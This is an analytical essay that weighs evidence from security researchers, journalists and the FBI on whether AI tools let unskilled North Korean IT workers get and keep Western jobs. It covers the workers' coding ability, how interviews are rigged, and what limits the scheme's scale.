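In 2026, several investigators published evidence from inside North Korean teams. Some had hired workers, one had joined a team's private chats, and others had studied files and browser histories. Anthropic mainly saw what the workers typed to Claude, but these investigators could also see what happened in interviews, in meetings and on employers' laptops.

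### Whether the workers can program

The closest view of workers writing code comes from *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2*, which Eldritch and García published in August 2026. They describe how they posed as managers of a fake cryptocurrency start-up and hired three developers through a recruiter for the scheme. They gave each developer a virtual desktop, supplied by the malware-analysis company ANY.RUN, that recorded almost everything the developer did on it.

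The developers, who called themselves Angelo, Jack and Lucas, worked fast but not well. They searched Google for the basics of building smart contracts, and once pasted a web address into a field meant for a cryptocurrency wallet address. They couldn't get the free currency that developers use for testing, and complained to ChatGPT that "all of them require real money now". The researchers thought Jack's web pages looked like generic AI output. The team also asked ChatGPT about simple things they didn't understand, and had it complete assignments when they could have asked their managers for help.

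This is direct evidence that the scheme puts weak programmers into development jobs, and it fits Anthropic's description of its accounts. But it covers only three people from one recruiter. The fake company hired them on trust, and an employer with a proper coding test might have rejected them. The researchers also sabotaged the work by cutting the network connection, hiding the mouse cursor and trapping Angelo in a loop of CAPTCHAs. They did not report blocking ChatGPT to see whether the developers could work without it.

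Security researchers at Flare and IBM followed workers at real employers, sometimes for months. They had internal documents, browser histories and text that workers had put through Google Translate, but did not publish how they got this material or how many workers it covered. The workers followed nearly the same routine every day. They opened a ticket (a written description of a task), translated it, asked ChatGPT how to solve it, translated the answer, looked a few things up and submitted the code.

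Their employers often became unhappy. Managers had to walk workers through a solution or help them with git branches, which developers use to keep unfinished changes separate. Some workers received performance improvement plans, and some lost their jobs.

These complaints support Anthropic's claim that the workers lacked skill but count against its claim that such workers satisfy their employers. The workers in Flare's material had ChatGPT and still disappointed their managers, so AI had not fully made up for their lack of skill. It may still have helped enough to make the job worthwhile, since even a job that ends badly can bring in a few months of an American salary.

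The evidence on language is more mixed. Flare judged the workers to be at least moderately proficient in English, which they used for most of their internal messages. They often wrote a message in English themselves, then translated it into Korean to check that it made sense. They depended heavily on Google Translate, which is much older than ChatGPT.

Jack's English was worse. He seemed to read from a live translation tool during meetings, and panicked when it apparently failed just before his turn to speak. The researchers let him skip his turn. This is the closest any of these investigations came to showing a worker with and without an AI tool, and Jack could not cope without it. But this was only one man, and the tool translated speech rather than writing code.

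McKenzie found a smaller sign of bluffing in another team. Two developers were billing a client for work on Auth0, a login product, while one of them told colleagues that he had no experience with it. That alone does not show that he couldn't program.

The strongest statement that North Korean operators can't code is about thieves rather than remote workers. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) analyzes a group that Hutchins and his employer, the security company Expel, call HexagonalRodent. The group offers software developers fake jobs and sends them coding tests that contain malware. It collected data on 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 developers' computers. Prompts the group accidentally leaked showed that AI had written two of its newest tools entirely. In WIRED's *AI Tools Are Helping Mediocre North Korean Hackers Steal Millions*, Hutchins said the operators "don't have the skills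 to write code" and that AI let them do things they otherwise could not.

The article reported that the group had stolen as much as $12 million in three months. That figure was the most the wallets could have held, and Hutchins could not establish how much the group took. Hardware keys protected many of the wallets. He traced money from at least 13 wallets to an address that North Korea was known to control.

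Hutchins had previously argued that generative AI was unlikely to make malware much easier to write, and he partly withdrew that view because of this case, which makes his judgement more persuasive. But like Anthropic, he inferred what the operators could not do from the tasks they gave to AI. OpenAI, whose model the group had used, described the usage as limited and found no "novel capabilities" in it.

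The case also involves theft rather than employment. Hutchins suspected the group might have started as IT workers, but found no evidence that it now does such work. Malware has to run on a victim's computer, often one with no security software, and no manager reviews the code or asks its author to explain it. An operator could succeed at theft with AI and still be unable to keep an engineering job.

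Governments still describe the workers as capable. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued jointly in July, states that they "often possess high-level skills" but offers no evidence. Flare found that one worker had used the name of North Korea's elite University of Sciences as a username. If he studied there, he received the training that Anthropic thinks is no longer necessary. None of the investigators established where the weak programmers they observed had studied.

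The evidence moderately favours Anthropic's view that some of these workers need AI for ordinary programming. Judging by the three developers at the fake company, the workforce is probably not uniformly skilled. But the samples are small or of unknown size, so they can't show whether such workers are typical, and they don't establish that the workers would produce nothing without AI.

### Who gets a worker through the interview

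McKenzie's account, published in September 2026, gives the most detail on how a team prepares someone for an interview. McKenzie gained the trust of a North Korean team and received invitations to two of its Slack workspaces. A member list showed nine active operatives in the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dalian.

A new recruit called Jasmine had no technical skills, work history or interview experience. She introduced herself to a colleague as "a new female dev", then corrected herself and said she was a caller. She asked constant questions, apologised in a panic and often mentioned that she was not yet "an adult". Within days the team had given her a persona, allowed her two to three weeks to build its online accounts, and booked her a live interview with a client's chief executive. Colleagues who already had contracts with that client would do the technical work.

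A staffing agency in the United States also helped the team by placing the operatives with clients. McKenzie concluded with high confidence that the agency was a front and that its head, a US citizen, was the team's facilitator. The agency head managed client relationships and covered for operatives when a placement went wrong.

The team used AI mainly to write Jasmine's cover story. ChatGPT supplied the persona's university and home address and wrote a timed five-minute introduction for the interview. The team generated employment histories using a fixed prompt with the rule "No U.S. companies", to make them hard for an American employer to check. It was preparing about 1,200 identities, all women born between 1995 and 1998.

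The team had chosen Jasmine for her spoken English, the agency had the connection to the client, and other people were going to do the work. A team could have arranged all of that before chatbots, with a person writing the script instead of ChatGPT. Her ChatGPT conversations alone would make her look like a good example of Anthropic's claim, because they would show someone with no skills getting in front of an employer within days.

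Another team relied on AI during the interview. *We've got a live one* (NBC News, 2026) describes how a man who became known as Jo applied in June 2025 for an AI job at Nisos, a corporate security company. Jared Hudson, its chief technology officer, noticed long pauses and thought Jo was reading AI-generated answers. In the next interview, a colleague asked how Jo's home had fared in a recent Florida hurricane that she had invented. Jo replied that his place was fine. Minutes later she asked him to share his screen, and he logged off. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that Jo's CV listed tools that had not existed when he claimed to have used them.

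Nisos pretended to hire Jo anyway and posted him a laptop with monitoring software on it. When Jo used it to sign in to his team's messaging system, Nisos could watch the whole team.

Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* describes a team that handled interviews in more than one way. Some operatives read ChatGPT's answers from a transparent window over the video call, so that they seemed to be looking at the interviewer. They also practised their accents with special apps. In other interviews, an American whom the team called a "native" appeared on camera while an operative supplied the technical answers remotely.

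The results were poor. In Nisos' *People, Process, Personas*, the company counted 166,893 applications and 76 job offers across 22 operatives in about nine months. Lagonsin (2026), in *North Korea IT fraud cell flooded US firms with 167,000 bids*, also gives the number of interviews, which was more than 21,645. About one application in eight led to an interview, but the team needed roughly 285 interviews for each offer. (Nisos describes 0.35% as the share of applications that led to an offer. The figure matches offers per interview; per application, the rate was about 0.05%.)

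The interview count may include short screening calls and several rounds for the same job, so the true failure rate per vacancy was probably lower. Even so, AI helped the team succeed occasionally by letting it apply and interview so often, not by making its members convincing candidates. The totals do not separate interviews that an American attended from those in which an operative read out ChatGPT's answers, so they do not show how much each method helped.

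The governments' warnings in 2026 were mostly about the workers' use of other people. In the July alert, they wrote that the workers were increasingly likely to use third-party proxies in job interviews, and even to have proxies meet clients in person. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), published on 13 October, describes dozens of teams hiring Americans and others for a growing range of tasks. The teams paid Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and meetings, take drug tests and submit fingerprints. They also hired freelancers from South Asia and West Africa to apply for jobs and do interviews. The FBI did not publish a count of such cases, but it attributed the trend to employers getting better at detecting the workers.

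AI can suggest an answer to a technical question, but it can't take a drug test or turn up in person. Teams seem to value this human help highly, since Nisos found that Americans who served as the face of a job could expect half of the salary. A team probably wouldn't give up that much if a chatbot could reliably do the same thing, although the Americans also provided an address and a place for the laptop. The evidence therefore fairly strongly favours the view that people matter more than AI in getting workers hired, and that AI helps during the interview but unreliably.

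### Whether training was the limit on scale

Anthropic's conclusion about the training bottleneck assumes that a shortage of trained workers was holding the scheme back. But a team also needs identities, facilitators and job offers, and the scarcest of these sets the limit. If each input is measured by the number of jobs it can support, then:

jobs held = the smallest of (workers, offers, laptop places, identities)

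With invented numbers, suppose AI doubles the number of people who can do the work:

| Input | Jobs it can support before AI | Jobs it can support with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers able to do the job | 200 | 400 |
| Job offers | 220 | 220 |
| Places for laptops with facilitators | 250 | 250 |
| Usable identities | 300 | 300 |
| **Jobs held** | **200** | **220** |

Doubling the number of usable workers would add only 10% more jobs, because the scheme would run out of offers. To grow further, it would need more offers, and then more facilitators. In practice these inputs overlap, since an American who attends an interview may also supply an identity and host the laptop, and AI that writes applications may bring in more offers.

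The team that Nisos watched seems to have been short of job offers more than anything else. During an investigation of about three months, the network's roughly 20 operatives had jobs at only five US companies. They spent their days applying and interviewing, and captains docked their pay by a dollar for each mistake in an application. Jo, who was probably one of the newer members, applied for about 5,000 jobs in a year. More people who could program would not have helped this team much unless they were also better at getting hired.

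Hutchins suspects the same problem affects the wider scheme. He thinks four years of mass layoffs in tech have probably hurt the IT workers and pushed North Korea to assign more people to theft. He offered no figures, but his view fits what Nisos saw.

Facilitators seem to be getting scarcer relative to the need for them. The FBI reported that teams now spread their laptops across more homes, with fewer in each, so that one raid does less damage. A team that does this needs more facilitators for the same number of jobs. The FBI also said that one reason teams hire facilitators is to hold more jobs at once.

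Subcontracting is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's claim. According to the FBI, North Korean workers increasingly get jobs at Western companies and then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, a fraction of the salary to do the work. Nisos found the same arrangement in the team it investigated, which called such a person a "bidder". Flare found a task list showing that a worker had won a project he couldn't do and passed it to another developer.

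Paying foreigners to do these jobs would make less sense if any North Korean with a chatbot could do them. Outside labour may be cheap and give a worker time to look for the next job, and it helps to hide the North Korean involvement. But Flare's example suggests that at least some teams still lacked the necessary skills when AI was already available. North Korea still selects promising children in elementary school and trains them in computer science, according to research by DTEX that NBC News cited in March 2026. That system also trains hackers, so its survival is only weak evidence that the IT workers still need it.

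The workers have also moved into occupations outside IT. *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, by the security company Huntress, describes suspected North Koreans in IT, sales and marketing, and the medical profession. According to ITPro's *Fake North Korean IT workers are rampant*, Huntress had found at least five suspected workers in jobs during 2026. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes three cases. In the first, three employees of an Australian healthcare company appeared to be North Koreans posing as Chinese. The second suspect worked at a financial services firm, and the third was a sales and marketing hire who had started 13 days earlier.

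A move into sales could mean that AI now lets North Korea use people who can't program. It could also mean that programming jobs have become hard to get. Barnhart of DTEX told NBC News that teams were expanding into customer service, insurance and translation, where employers check applicants less closely than in software. Looser checks could explain the move without any change in the workers' skills. Five people are too few to show which explanation is right, and working for a healthcare company does not necessarily mean doing medical work.

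Hutchins provides the best support for Anthropic on scale. He said that North Korea sends hundreds of people abroad for IT operations, that "only a few of them really know what they're doing", and that hacking groups keep adding operators because they can give them an AI model. He counted up to 31 operators in six teams at HexagonalRodent, based on 31 campaign codes that may not each belong to one person. If he is right, AI has made some people useful who otherwise wouldn't have been. But his evidence is again from hacking, which operators can do without an employer hiring them.

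The scheme began growing before AI could do much programming. Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, told NBC News that Covid "opened the Pandora's box" by making so many jobs remote. Group-IB, a security company, traced one network of false developer personas back to at least 2021, when someone connected to it was trying to buy verified accounts on Upwork. File timestamps suggest that the network's collection of sample replies to employers also dates from 2021. The network's members later used ChatGPT to make their English sound more natural. The older of the two Slack workspaces that McKenzie joined dates from July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out.

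AI could still have accelerated growth that remote work had started, but CrowdStrike's count of affected companies and the estimates of the workforce are not good enough to show whether it did. Training probably limited how many capable developers North Korea could send abroad. AI has probably loosened that limit, but there is only weak evidence that AI has removed it. The team we know most about had more trouble getting hired than doing the work.
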